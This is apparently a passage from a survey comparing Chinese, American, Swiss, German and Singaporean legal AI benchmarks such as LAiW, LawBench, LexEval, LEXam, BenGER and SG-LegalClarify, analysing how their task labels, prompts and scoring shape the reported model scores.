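The experts preferred two of the legal models to GPT-4 on judicial reasoning, so the legal models' good ROUGE scores on this task were not just an accident of the metric. Fuzi-Mingcha may have done best because its developers had built the form of the syllogism into it to make its writing more like a court's. The experts were supposed to judge more than style, including whether the reasoning was complete, whether it invented facts and whether it cited the law correctly. But they gave a single overall mark, so it is unclear how much of Fuzi-Mingcha's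 advantage came from sounding like a judge.

GPT-4 beat the reference answer 85% of the time in consultation and 38% of the time in judicial reasoning, but the reference answers were too different for these rates to show that it was better at giving advice. The consultation references were answers from an older dataset that ChatGPT had reworded, while the judicial reasoning references were real court judgments on crimes such as kidnapping, robbery and fraud. GPT-4's 38% against real judgments may be the greater achievement.

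The rewording probably also helped ChatGPT's automatic score. ChatGPT beat GPT-4 by almost five points on consultation, where wording like its own raises the ROUGE score, but the experts preferred GPT-4. Otherwise, ROUGE ranked the six models in nearly the same order as the experts did on both tasks, even though the automatic reasoning test used loan disputes and the experts read criminal cases. ROUGE may therefore be good enough to rank models within one LAiW writing task, but its scores can't be compared with F1 scores. GPT-4's 42.7 on consultation would be a poor F1 score, yet the experts thought most of its answers were better than the reference.

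The experts often disagreed. Fuzi-Mingcha's win rate on judicial reasoning was 74% with one expert, 26% with another and 94% with the third. All three placed it above GPT-4, but for the second expert the difference was only two questions out of 50. Dai and colleagues report agreement scores of 0.52 to 0.63 for judicial reasoning and 0.52 to 0.80 for consultation. If these scores are the share of cases in which two experts gave the same mark, those for judicial reasoning are not much better than the 0.5 expected by chance. Dai and colleagues suggest that the experts' legal backgrounds affected how they judged legal logic, whereas on consultation they relied more on fluency, which is easier to agree on.

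The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's. Some small legal models had become good at writing like a court but were still poor at short questions with fixed answers. Nobody checked whether their mistakes on the short questions carried over into their longer answers, so the evidence doesn't show that they reasoned badly when they wrote.

### The syllogism came later

The first version of the paper, from October 2023, grouped the tasks into the same three levels, but it treated charges and prison terms as one task, for a total of 13. It ranked the levels from easy to difficult, called them basic legal NLP (natural language processing), basic legal application and complex legal application, and mentioned the syllogism only in passing. In the second version, from February 2024, Dai and colleagues kept this grouping and tied the levels to the steps of the syllogism.

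This helps explain why some tasks fit their level poorly. Summarising a judgment is a standard NLP task, so it made sense in a level with that name, but it is an odd way to find the premises of a case that a judge has already decided. Exam questions are a reasonable test of basic legal application, but answering them isn't an intermediate step in a judge's syllogism.

The first version reported results for only eight models, on four of the five basic tasks. It was still useful for judging the effect of legal training, because it included the general models from which two of the legal models were developed. ChatLaw scored about the same as its base model, Ziya-LLaMA, on article recommendation (67.1 against 66.4) but much lower on element recognition (31.3 against 58.4). LaWGPT did worse than its base model on all four tasks, and Dai and colleagues suggest that its training had fitted it too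 closely to its own tasks.

Scores from the two versions aren't always comparable. ChatGPT's classification results are the same in both, but its ROUGE-L score for summarisation rises from 32.3 to 39.9, and every other model in both tables also improves. The team probably changed how it calculated ROUGE. The second version added the other two levels, ten more models and the expert comparison.

### How researchers use LAiW now

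Researchers now seem to cite LAiW more often than they run it. The survey *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* includes it among four Chinese benchmarks in a table of models, and PLawBench lists it as the benchmark organised by the legal syllogism. But two recent papers on training legal models, *Unilaw-R1* (2025) and *LRAS* (2026), test on LawBench and on LexEval, a larger Chinese benchmark, and not on LAiW. There is therefore little evidence of how current models would do on it. GPT-4 already had near-perfect scores on article recommendation, case recognition and charge prediction, so those tasks could hardly distinguish between today's best models.

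Three general Chinese models scored higher on LAiW than every model that had been adapted to law. The scores therefore give little support for adapting general models, although the review *LLMs4All* says that LAiW exposes gaps in general Chinese models and shows that they need to be adapted to law.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, classify LAiW and LegalBench as benchmarks that focus on legal reasoning. They add that researchers usually check the steps of a model's reasoning against expert-written criteria. LAiW's automatic scores don't include such a check. Twelve of its 14 tasks ask for a label, a name, a summary or a copied passage, and for the other two, ROUGE compares only the answer's wording with that of a reference answer.

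*ChJGBench* (2026), a benchmark of complete Chinese judgments, similarly argues that isolated tasks are a poor match for the work of courts, which have to combine findings of fact, legal reasoning and a final ruling in one decision. It criticises benchmarks such as LawBench and LexEval, but the same criticism applies to LAiW. LAiW names its levels after the parts of a judge's reasoning but never requires a model to work through a single case at every level.

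## The same legal material under different labels

Nine of LawBench's 20 tasks and six of LAiW's 14 draw on the same five sources, but the two benchmarks usually put this material under different labels. Comparing the labels helps show how much a reader can learn from one such as "basic" or "complex".

### Five shared sources

This table shows where each source appears in both benchmarks, with GPT-4's zero-shot score in brackets. The last column gives the closest LegalBench type, judging by Guha and colleagues' definitions.

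| Source | LawBench | LAiW | Nearest LegalBench type |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL2018: criminal cases | Applying: write the article number (52.5) | Basic information retrieval: pick one of three articles (99.2) | Rule-recall for LawBench's version, rule-conclusion for LAiW's |
| CJRC: questions about court documents | Understanding: answer from the text (56.5) | Complex legal application: copy the clause that answers (96.2) | Interpretation |
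| LAIC2021: civil disputes | Understanding: pick the point in dispute from 16 (41.7) | Legal foundation inference: pick it from 10 (80.5) | Issue-spotting |
| CrimeKgAssistant: questions from the public | Understanding: sort by topic (44.0) | Complex legal application: answer the question (42.7) | Issue-spotting for sorting, none for answering |
| JEC-QA: exam questions | Memorising: knowledge questions (55.2); applying: case questions (48.6) | Legal foundation inference: exam questions in one task (53.1) | Rule-recall for knowledge, rule-conclusion for cases |

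LawBench places finding the right article of law at its highest level, while LAiW places it at its lowest. Answering a question from a judgment is at LawBench's middle level and LAiW's highest. LAiW takes that task from the CJRC dataset, which it also uses at its lowest level for the much easier task of telling criminal cases from civil ones.

One LegalBench task is to read a decision of the Tax Court of Canada and identify the outcome. This is much like answering a CJRC question, but Guha and colleagues classify it as rhetorical understanding.

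The benchmarks sometimes use different names for the same source. Fei and colleagues say their reading questions come from the 2019 CAIL competition, while Dai and colleagues name CJRC. These are almost certainly the same dataset. *Lawformer* (2021), a paper on a language model for long Chinese legal documents, confirms that the competition published CJRC, and both benchmark papers link to the same competition page. The dataset paper, *CJRC* (2019), describes questions answered by a passage, questions answered by yes or no, and questions the document can't answer. Fei and colleagues report removing the last two kinds from their data.

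LawBench and LAiW have some similar tasks that use different data. Both include charge prediction and prison-term prediction, but LawBench takes these from CAIL2018, while LAiW uses two other collections of criminal cases. For picking out names and stolen goods, the two benchmarks use data from different years of the CAIL competition.

Benchmarks that draw on the same source still mostly use different questions. *CAIL2018* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) describes a dataset of more than 2.6 million criminal cases, each labelled with the law articles, charges and prison term. LawBench's article task uses 500 of these cases and LAiW's uses 1,000, so few cases are likely to appear in both.

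### Finding the article, with and without options

GPT-4's scores on article prediction differ by almost 47 points between the two benchmarks, and the prompts go a long way towards explaining why.

LawBench gives the model the facts and the charge, and the model must write the number of the article that applies, without any options or quoted articles in the prompt. According to *Overview of CAIL2018* (2018), the competition's data covers 183 articles of the Criminal Law. LAiW gives the model the facts without the charge, but it offers only three article numbers and summarises each. The three articles cover theft, intentional injury and traffic offences. A model that guessed at random would be right about a third of the time on LAiW and almost never on LawBench.

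LAiW's options differ so much that a model can find the right one by elimination. The prompt describes Article 133 as covering major accidents that cause death, serious injury or heavy losses, but the crime that Dai and colleagues selected under this article is dangerous driving. A drunk driver whom the police stopped before he hit anyone wouldn't fit that description. The model can still choose Article 133, because the driver hasn't stolen anything or attacked anyone.

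LawBench's scoring is also harsher. A case can have several correct articles. The program splits the reply at a particular Chinese punctuation mark and reads only one number from each piece. If a case has two correct articles and the model names both but joins them with "and", the program counts only one. Precision is then 1 and recall is 1/2, so a fully correct answer gets an F1 score of 0.67.

The format also changes the gap between the models' scores. GPT-4 beats ChatGPT by 23 points on LawBench's version of the task (52.5 against 29.5) but by only 0.15 points on LAiW's. LAiW's results alone would suggest that the two models are about equally good at finding the law.

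Answer options don't help every model. Wisdom-Interrogatory, one of the legal models, scored 32.8 on LawBench's version but 0.4 on LAiW's, where it gave no usable answer 99% of the time. It may have known some of the articles but been unable to answer in the form LAiW required.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the options, because the cases differ, LAiW supplies the gist of the law as well as the options, and the two teams may have used different versions of GPT-4. A cleaner experiment would give one model the same cases in four versions, with and without options and with and without the text of the articles. Still, a gap of 47 points on cases from one dataset is far too large for the labels to be a good guide to difficulty. The task at LawBench's highest level is the harder one, but both versions would be classed as basic in LAiW.

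### Other gaps between matching tasks

The CJRC scores differ by 40 points, and this time the task with the more demanding label is easier. LAiW instructs the model to copy a clause from the document and keeps only questions with a single reference answer. LawBench instructs the model to answer concisely and includes questions whose answer is spread over several passages. One such question is who borrowed money from the lender, and the answer is two people's names.

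LawBench compares the model's answer with the reference piece by piece, so extra words lower the score. If the reference is four characters long and the model writes a correct twelve-character sentence that contains it, recall is 1 but precision is 1/3, and F1 is 0.5. Copying therefore helps the score greatly, but only LAiW's prompt requires it.

Fei and colleagues suspected the legal model Fuzi-Mingcha of contamination because it scored 97.6 on LawBench's version of this task. On LAiW's version it scored 80.5, well below GPT-4 and ChatGPT. If it had memorised CJRC's answers, it should have done very well on both. Training on questions in a form close to LawBench's would explain the results better, although the two benchmarks may also contain different questions.

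GPT-4 scored 41.7 on LawBench and 80.5 on LAiW at identifying the point in dispute, although both benchmarks give the model a list of options to choose from. LawBench lists 16 options, including "liability determination", "liability division" and "liability assumption", which are hard even for a person to tell apart. LAiW kept only the ten most common points in dispute, and only cases with a single point in dispute.

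Overlapping options may also explain why GPT-4 sorted only 44% of the public's questions correctly. LawBench's 20 topics include both "traffic accidents" and "personal injury". LAiW's question from the driver who collided with a tricycle would fit either topic, since the accident injured people. LegalBench avoids this problem by asking a separate yes/no question about each area of law. In that format, GPT-4 scored above 95% on traffic, immigration and estates, but only 70.6% on torts (civil wrongs such as negligence).

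The three JEC-QA exam tasks have different labels, but they all use questions with four options and one correct answer. Their scores are much closer together than those for article prediction. On LAiW's inference task, GPT-4's accuracy was 53.0%, between its scores on LawBench's memorising and applying tasks. ChatGPT's was 37.9%, about two points above its better LawBench score.

### What else a reader needs to know about a task

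The comparisons suggest five facts that a description of a legal task should include, whatever its label:

- **Whether the prompt supplies the rule.** If it does, the model can succeed without knowing the law. This is why the two versions of article prediction have different LegalBench types in the table. LAiW's version is built much like `ucc_v_common_law`, where the prompt explains two bodies of law and the model picks the one that governs a contract.
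- **Whether there are options, and how many.** Nearly all the models that Guha and colleagues tested struggled with two rhetorical-understanding tasks, and both of these have at least six categories.
- **How long the text is.** In LegalBench, the three commercial models averaged only 74 to 75% on company disclosures of one or two pages, well below their scores on short contract clauses. Both are yes/no interpretation tasks.
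- **How many steps the answer takes.** LegalBench's simplest diversity task has one plaintiff and one defendant, so the model compares one pair of home states. The hardest has two of each, which makes four pairs, and the model must also add up claims. Both are rule-conclusion tasks.
- **How the answer is scored.** A metric that compares wording penalises a correct paraphrase, and one that gives credit for near misses can make a weak model look good.

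Here is one task from each benchmark described in these terms:

| | LegalBench: `ucc_v_common_law` | LawBench: prison term, with the article | LAiW: similar case matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Rule-conclusion | Applying | Legal foundation inference |
| Rule in the prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Options | Two | None; the answer is a number of months | Two |
| Length of text | 21 words on average | 939 characters on average, 23,421 at most | Three cases of up to 2,000 characters each |
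| Steps | Decide whether the contract is for goods, then name the law | Find the range in the article, weigh the circumstances, choose a term | Compare two cases with a third, then decide which is closer |
| Score | Balanced accuracy | Log-distance | F1 |

In the contract task, the rule determines the answer, while in the prison-term task, the article only limits the range of possible terms. A lawyer could therefore reasonably trust a model with one task and not the other. The labels "rule-conclusion" and "applying" don't reflect this difference, since both suggest that a model reaches an outcome from a rule and some facts.

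The number of steps is the hardest of the five facts to state, because it depends on how finely one divides the reasoning. Readers can find the other four in the prompt and the scoring code.

### What each benchmark leaves out

The benchmarks' gaps reflect both the available data and their makers' views of law. LegalBench has 58 tasks on contracts and 58 on corporate law, but one on evidence and none in which a model chooses a criminal charge or a sentence. Sixteen tasks classify the legal problems people describe in forum posts, but no task requires the model to advise the person who wrote the post.

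The Chinese benchmarks have roughly the opposite gaps. Both test charges, sentences and advice to the public, but neither includes a task on reviewing contract clauses, LegalBench's largest subject. LawBench has no task on searching for past cases, and LAiW has none on reciting laws. LawBench also removed the unanswerable questions from its reading task, so it doesn't test whether a model responds correctly when a document doesn't contain the answer. *Lawformer* reports 948 such questions among the 9,532 in the competition's 2020 edition of CJRC.

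Hu and colleagues' survey of legal evaluations describes JudiFair, a benchmark that tests whether a model treats similar defendants alike, which LegalBench, LawBench and LAiW do not. JudiFair changes one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, in 1,100 Chinese court documents to make about 177,000 versions. A model is inconsistent if its predicted sentence changes when only a legally irrelevant detail has changed.

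LawBench's prison-term score would barely reflect such a bias. Suppose a court sentenced a man and a woman to ten months each in otherwise identical cases, and a model predicts ten months for the man and twelve for the woman. The first prediction scores 1 and the second about 0.97 under the log-distance formula that fits the paper's description.

### Does precedent matter in Chinese law?

LAiW includes a similar case matching task from the 2019 CAIL competition. Dai and colleagues chose it because they think fairness requires courts in any legal system to decide similar cases in similar ways. The task is at odds with the stronger versions of Fei and colleagues' argument that Chinese judges rely on codes and not on precedents.

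Chinese researchers have also worked extensively on case search. Hu and colleagues list several Chinese datasets for it, including LeCaRD, with 107 queries, and its successor LeCaRDv2, with 800 queries and 55,192 candidate cases. This work and the official requirement that judges search for similar cases in some disputes are good evidence that past decisions matter in Chinese law. LawBench omits case search for practical reasons, so the omission isn't evidence that the skill is unimportant.

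GPT-4 did little better than chance on similar case matching, but it was almost perfect at picking a statute article from LAiW's three options. A model can therefore score well on a statute task and still be poor at comparing cases.

The task only partly tests reasoning from precedent, however. The model compares descriptions of the facts and picks the closer case. It doesn't have to work out what a court decided in that case, or whether the decision should affect the new one. An American lawyer would regard those steps as the main part of the job, though LegalBench has no task that requires them either.

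Researchers could adapt LawBench's prison-term experiment to measure how much precedent matters. They could add two or three similar decided cases instead of the text of the article, which mostly didn't help. If predictions became more accurate, that would be evidence that past cases contain information about sentencing that the statute doesn't.

### Do the taxonomies need to agree?

The disagreement between the three taxonomies may not be a fault, because they classify tasks for different purposes. Choosing an article of law requires a student to apply knowledge, and it also gives a judge the major premise of a syllogism, so LawBench and LAiW can both be right about that task. Fei and colleagues (LawBench) wanted, among other things, to compare how models and people learn. Dai and colleagues (LAiW) wanted to know whether courts could rely on a model, and Guha and colleagues (LegalBench)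 wanted terms that American lawyers already use. Fei and colleagues also don't claim that their categories are cleanly separated, since they filed each task under the main ability it needs.

Hu and colleagues add that IRAC fits common-law systems more naturally than civil-law ones. That could be another reason for countries to use different schemes, but the shared sources give it only limited support. Most of the Chinese tasks fit fairly easily into one of LegalBench's types. The exception is answering a question from a member of the public, which would not fit any LegalBench type even if the question came from the United States.

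This defence is convincing as long as the labels only describe tasks. It is weaker when researchers average scores by label and draw conclusions about what models can do. Nine of LAiW's tasks have a clear counterpart in LawBench, so their scores can be averaged under either set of labels. The nine are article recommendation, element recognition, named entities, summarisation, points in dispute, charges, prison terms, case understanding and consultation. These are the results, recalculated from LAiW's published scores:

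| Model | LAiW: basic | LAiW: inference | LAiW: complex | LawBench: understanding | LawBench: applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.2 | 82.0 | 69.4 | 76.5 | 76.9 |
| ChatGPT | 70.3 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 66.0 | 73.3 |

Under LAiW's labels, GPT-4 seems noticeably weaker at complex work, while ChatGPT is about equally good at every level. Under LawBench's labels, GPT-4 is equally good at both levels, and ChatGPT is seven points better at applying the law than at understanding it. Both comparisons use the same answers and marks. The averages mix F1 with ROUGE, so neither set is a sound measure of ability, but both papers also average different metrics together. A claim that a model is good at the basics and poor at complex reasoning, or the reverse, therefore needs to remain true when someone else sorts the tasks.

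## Benchmarks built for one legal system: LexEval, LEXam, BenGER and SG-LegalClarify

LawBench and LAiW mostly reuse existing datasets built by computer scientists. Four later benchmarks, from China, Switzerland, Germany and Singapore, rely more on each country's lawyers, law exams and methods of legal training.

### LexEval: six abilities, including ethics

The largest of the four is Chinese. In *LexEval*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2024) collected 14,150 questions in 23 tasks and grouped them by six abilities. They drew on Bloom's taxonomy and on how lawyers work. The last two columns of this table average the published task scores of GPT-4 and Qwen-14B-Chat, a Chinese model, which came first and second of the 38 models tested:

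| Ability | Tasks | Questions | Example | GPT-4 | Qwen-14B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 3 | 1,800 | Say how an amendment changed the law | 27.8 | 26.0 |
| Understanding | 5 | 1,900 | Pick the fact that a piece of evidence supports | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| Logic inference | 6 | 4,400 | Work out when a temporary bank account expires | 59.9 | 54.3 |
| Discrimination | 2 | 800 | Find the mistake in a legal document | 37.5 | 31.0 |
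| Generation | 4 | 2,750 | Write the court's analysis of a case | 23.2 | 28.0 |
| Ethics | 3 | 2,500 | Recognise a breach of privacy | 65.4 | 44.7 |

In LexEval, "discrimination" means judging the value of legal information, such as which past case is most relevant. Discrimination and generation roughly correspond to evaluating and creating, the higher levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which LawBench dropped. LawBench's "applying" level includes both choosing an article of law and writing advice to the public, whereas LexEval separates reaching an answer from writing one. Its scores can therefore show that a model is good at the first and poor at the second. However, "generation", which includes translation and summarising, describes the form of the answer more than a kind of reasoning.

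LexEval also scores its tasks more consistently than LawBench or LAiW. Li and colleagues turned every task outside the generation level into multiple-choice questions and scored them by accuracy. They scored the generation tasks by ROUGE-L, so those scores still can't be compared with the others.

Even with the same metric, some levels have harder questions than others. In the article-prediction task, the wrong options are randomly chosen articles that don't fit the case, which makes them easier to rule out than options written to mislead. Some questions have several correct options. If a model must select all of them and no others, four options allow 15 possible answers, so a random guess would be right about 7% of the time. GPT-4 scored 14.0% on changes in the law over time, which is very poor but may still be better than guessing.

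Eleven tasks come from existing datasets and two from China's national exam for lawyers. Eighteen legal experts wrote the questions for the other ten, including all three ethics tasks, and were paid 70 US cents per approved question.

GPT-4 averaged 52.4 across all tasks, 3.8 points ahead of Qwen-14B-Chat, but its lead shrinks to 1.3 points when the ethics tasks are excluded. Whether these tasks should count towards a legal score depends on what they measure. One question asks which statements show prejudice, and the options include the claim that women should do the washing and cooking. Another asks which action violates someone's privacy, and the answer is a doctor revealing patients' conditions without authorisation.

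Most adults could answer such questions without legal training. The questions also test only whether a model recognises unfairness. A model could answer them all correctly and still treat similar defendants differently, which is the failure JudiFair tests for.

The legal models again did worse than the best general ones. Fuzi-Mingcha, the strongest legal model, averaged 30.2 overall, but it had the highest generation average of all 38 models, mainly because it scored 57.8 on summaries, where GPT-4 scored 25.0. Small legal models also did well on some of LAiW's writing tasks.

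### LEXam: 340 law exams from Zurich

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) takes all its questions from 340 exams held between 2016 and 2023 in 116 courses at the University of Zurich. The version presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 has 7,537 questions, 2,841 open and 4,696 multiple choice. The questions are in English or German and cover Swiss, international and comparative law. The benchmark groups them by course, legal area, language and jurisdiction.

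Fan and colleagues made LEXam's multiple-choice questions by recombining statements from a much smaller set of exam questions. The original exams had 398 multiple-choice and 363 true/false questions, which they split into single statements. Each multiple-choice question in LEXam presents two to five of these statements, and each option is a combination, such as "only i and iii". Five statements can be true or false in 32 ways, so a question can have up to 32 options.

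This lets the number of options vary without changing the law being tested. On 385 questions with five statements each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.6% with four options and 35.6% with 32. GPT-4o fell from 53.7% to 21.8%. Lucky guesses explain part of the drop, since a random guess is right 25% of the time with four options and 3% with 32. Elimination probably matters too, because a model that judges one or two statements correctly can often rule out the other three options when there are only four, but with all 32 it has to judge every statement correctly.

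A model can therefore score low on the hardest version even if it judges most statements correctly. If it judged each statement correctly 81% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right about 35% of the time, which is almost exactly Gemini's score. In the main multiple-choice test, which has 16 options, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with about 52% each.

In the open questions, the tested model writes a reasoned answer. Each question comes with a professor's model answer and guidance on the expected reasoning, such as spotting an issue or applying a rule. Three language models (GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3) each compare the answer with the professor's, and the lowest score counts. This limits the effect if one of them overrates answers from its own model family. Two co-authors with doctoral-level legal training wrote the marking instructions, which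 penalise invented or incorrect citations of statutes.

Fan and colleagues checked this method on 50 answers that three legal experts had marked from 0 to 10. The experts' marks differed by about two points on average. For each expert in turn, the researchers compared the expert's mark and the AI judges' mark with the average of the other two experts. The AI judges were closer to that average on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, so at least on this sample they were a reasonable substitute for another expert.

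GPT-5 had the highest score on the open questions, 70.2 out of 100, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 67.4. GPT-4o scored 56.9 and the small Llama-3.1-8B only 10.0. Fan and colleagues couldn't obtain the students' own results, so it's unclear what grade an answer scoring 70 would have earned in Zurich.

### BenGER: subsumption, element by element

*BenGER* follows legal training more closely than LEXam because its marking scheme gives points for each step that German law students learn. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) built it around subsumption, which means checking the facts of a case against each element of a legal norm.

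Suppose Lena leaves her bicycle outside a library, and Jonas rides away on it, meaning to keep it. Under section 242 of the German Criminal Code, theft means taking someone else's movable property with the intention of unlawfully appropriating it. A student would examine whether Jonas "took" the bicycle in four steps:

1. ***Obersatz*, the proposition to examine:** Jonas may have committed theft under section 242. For this, he must have taken the bicycle.
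2. ***Definition*:** Taking means ending another person's control of a thing and establishing new control, without that person's consent.
3. ***Subsumtion*, matching the facts to the definition:** Lena still controlled the bicycle while she was in the library. Jonas ended her control by riding away, and she hadn't agreed to it.
4. ***Ergebnis*, the result:** Jonas took the bicycle.

The student then does the same for the other elements, though the obvious ones need only a few words. If Jonas had meant to return the bicycle after an hour, he would still have taken it, but without the intention that theft requires, so a student who skipped that element would convict him of the wrong offence.

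These steps resemble IRAC, and BenGER's marking scheme shows how much each is worth:

| What earns points | Nearest IRAC step | Points |
|---|---|---|
| *Obersatz*: finding the issues and the right norms | Issue, and part of Rule | 20 |
| *Definition*: knowing what the norm's terms mean | Rule | 15 |
| *Subsumtion*: tying the facts to those terms | Application | 25 |
| *Ergebnis*: reaching the right result | Conclusion | 20 |
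| Following the four steps throughout | None | 10 |
| Structure, language and citations | None | 10 |

The main difference is the separate step for definitions. If a model answered "Texas" in the BusinessMart case, a written definition of "high-level officers" would show whether it had misunderstood the term or misread the facts.

The marking scheme also includes a rule from German exam practice that a marker must not punish the same error twice. If an answer gets an early step wrong but reasons soundly from there, the later steps still earn points. LegalBench's graders are stricter and give no credit for analysis if an explanation contains any error. BenGER also gives at most 20 points for the right result, whereas LegalBench's rule-conclusion tasks score only the result.

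BenGER has 596 cases that require a full written solution and 531 short questions that require a yes or no with reasons. A journal for law students had already published 581 of the cases. Legal experts on the research team wrote the other 15, along with the short questions. GPT-5.4-mini marks the solutions, and an answer passes with 50 points, the equivalent of the lowest passing grade in German law exams. These are the results for five of the 12 systems tested:

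| System | New cases: points | Published cases: points | Published cases: passed | Short questions: right yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3 | 61.8 | 83% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.3 | 58.7 | 76% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 60.4 | 78% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.1 | 50.1 | 45% | 73% |
| Llama 4 | 37.8 | 36.1 | 4% | 77% |

Llama 4 answered the short yes/no questions correctly almost as often as GPT-5.4, but it passed 4% of the time on the published cases, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. The two kinds of question differ in more than length, but someone who saw only the yes/no accuracy would not know that Llama 4 nearly always fails a German law exam.

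The strong and weak systems also tended to fail differently. The leading closed systems sometimes wrote more than 2,000 words but still wrote too little about the central problems. The open-weight systems more often wrote well-organised solutions based on the wrong legal norms, which Nagl and colleagues describe as choosing the wrong law rather than misapplying the right one.

Human participants, most of them law students, also worked on the 15 new cases. They had two hours per case and could use legal databases and the internet. They averaged 50.0 points without AI and 65.7 with it, and the leading systems scored about as well on their own as the participants did with AI. The comparison provides little evidence of how experienced lawyers would perform, because none took part.

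The order of the systems is more reliable than their exact marks. Five other AI judges ranked the 12 systems in nearly the same order. But when the researchers tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could replace a human reviewer, it passed the test for solutions written by people and failed it for solutions written by models, the kind the ranking depends on. The test used only 45 solutions, 15 of them from models.

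### SG-LegalClarify: noticing what is missing

SG-LegalClarify tests whether a model notices when a legal question lacks facts needed to answer it. Clients often leave out such facts, whereas exam questions usually include them. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, released the benchmark in November 2026 with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency. Sehwag (2026), in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*, gives the example of a driver who wants to know the penalty for speeding on an expressway, which depends on the type of vehicle, the speed and the driver's existing demerit points.

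Legal professionals wrote 1,100 questions on ten areas of Singapore law, including criminal, employment, property and family law. They deliberately left necessary facts out of 760 questions. Each of those 760 also has a complete version, for a total of 1,860 scenarios. The model can ask a simulated user for more information before it answers.

Three AI judges then mark the response against criteria that experts wrote, 12,546 in all. The criteria follow IRAC, and unlike in LegalBench, a model has to work through all four steps on the same facts.

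Without web search, the 19 models met an average of 53.8% of the mandatory criteria, and the best met 69.8%. With web search, the average rose to 63.0% and the best score to 77.8%. Even with web search, models still had difficulty finding the right law and met only 56.5% of the criteria for recalling rules.

Models asked no question in about 39% of the scenarios with missing facts, and asked unnecessary questions in about 28% of the complete ones. Both rates are needed to judge a model, because it could avoid the first mistake by always asking and the second by never asking. If deciding whether to ask is treated as a yes/no task, the models' balanced accuracy was about two thirds, compared with 50% for guessing, so they could detect missing information to some extent but not reliably.

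On average, models asked about only 39% of the missing facts that the experts considered relevant. A model that asks the driver for the speed but not the type of vehicle still can't work out the penalty.

When the models did ask about everything and had web search available, they reached the correct conclusion in 55.6% of trials. They reached an incorrect one in 32.1% and gave no conclusion in the remaining 12.3%. Better questions alone would therefore not make these models safe to rely on, because they often went wrong even when they had all the facts. Sehwag doesn't give separate scores for the 19 models, so a law firm can't use the announcement to choose between them.

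### Translating a benchmark, or moving it to another country

Developers who want to test a model on another country's law could translate an existing benchmark, which changes the language but keeps the original law, or adapt it to the new country's law. The four benchmarks give some evidence of what can go wrong in each case, though none tests the same question in two languages or under two legal systems.

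LEXam provides the most relevant evidence on translation. Models did better on its English questions than on its German ones, and better on international and general topics than on Swiss law. But the English and German questions come from different exams, so the gap could be due to the language, the law or the difficulty of the questions. Fan and colleagues chose not to translate the questions because legal meaning can shift in translation.

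In the bicycle case, for example, German criminal law calls Lena's control over her bicycle *Gewahrsam*. This differs from *Besitz*, a civil-law concept, and both differ from ownership. A translator could reasonably render either German term as "possession". A marker comparing a translated answer with a translated key might then miss an error or see one where there was none.

The English version of the LexEval paper seems to give months as years in one task. The model has to predict a criminal's punishment from the options 0–10 years, 10–25 years, 25–80 years, life imprisonment and death. Chinese law caps fixed prison terms at 25 years, even for someone convicted of several crimes, so the first three options were probably in months. This would also explain why GPT-4 scored only 53.7% on the task, because most ordinary sentences are under ten years and the question would be easy if the options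 were in years.

Switzerland would be a good place to measure the effect of language by itself, because its federal statutes have equally authoritative versions in German, French and Italian. Researchers could give models the same question about the same law in all three languages, using each version's official terms.

Moving a benchmark to another country changes much more, including the answer key and the list of facts a good lawyer would want to know. In a country without demerit points, for example, the speeding question would no longer be missing that fact, and a model would not need to ask about it.

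Knowledge of the law also seems to carry over between countries less well than general skills do. On LexEval, Qwen-14B-Chat picked the right article of Chinese criminal law 91.0% of the time and GPT-4 only 68.3%. On legal calculations, such as working out deadlines, GPT-4 scored 66.0% and Qwen 44.7%. A model may therefore be useful for calculations in a country even if it does poorly on questions about that country's laws. The evidence is weak, though, because the article questions come from a public dataset that Qwen's developers may have used in training.

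Singapore's law draws on English common law, but Sehwag points out that a model with a general knowledge of common law can reach the wrong answer where Singapore's own statutes and principles differ. The low scores for recalling rules fit this explanation but don't confirm it, because the benchmark has no matching questions on English law to show whether the same models do better there.

Nagl and colleagues similarly warn against applying BenGER's scores to any other jurisdiction, even though they regard subsumption as the German form of the legal syllogism, which civil-law countries share. Li and colleagues, by contrast, believe the six abilities LexEval tests are universal, although they acknowledge that its tasks mainly cover statute law.

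These positions are compatible, because a set of categories is much easier to reuse in another legal system than the questions and marks that go with it. An Austrian law school could probably keep BenGER's four steps, but it would still need to check every case and model answer against Austrian law and decide how many points a good definition is worth.

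## Newer designs: graded legal work and generated problems

Short questions with fixed answers are easy to score, but they leave out most of what a lawyer does with a case, and a model can answer them correctly for the wrong reason. Researchers have tried two alternatives. Some give the model a whole piece of legal work and grade the result against a rubric, a list of criteria that experts have written for that task. BenGER and SG-LegalClarify work this way. Others write a program that generates legal problems with their solutions, so they can make a problem harder one step at a time and see where a model starts to fail.

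### PLawBench: interviewing, analysing and drafting

*PLawBench*, a Chinese benchmark from January 2026, has 850 questions that follow three stages of a lawyer's work.

In the 60 consultation questions, a client tells a long, confused story and leaves out important facts. Some clients say they were "defrauded" when the legal term for what happened is different. The model has to ask for the missing facts. It gets three points for asking about a fact that decides the case, such as whether a particular person signed an IOU, two for one that substantially affects the outcome, and one for a detail. It gets no points if it suggests backdating a contract.

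The 750 case-analysis questions have separate points for the conclusion, the facts, the reasoning and the statutes, with the most weight on reasoning. In some questions, the steps must come in the right order. In one, a furniture company may have copied images that a designer made with AI prompts. The model must first establish that copyright protects the images, and then whether the company infringed it. If the model reverses these steps, it gets no points for reasoning.

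In the 40 drafting questions, the model writes a statement of claim or a defence from a client's rambling account, which includes unreasonable demands and misused legal terms.

The team recruited 39 lawyers and doctoral students, all of whom had passed the national bar exam. One expert drafted each case and a reference answer, a second reviewed them blind, and senior experts settled disputes. The work took about three hours per question, or some 2,550 hours in total, and produced roughly 12,500 rubric items.

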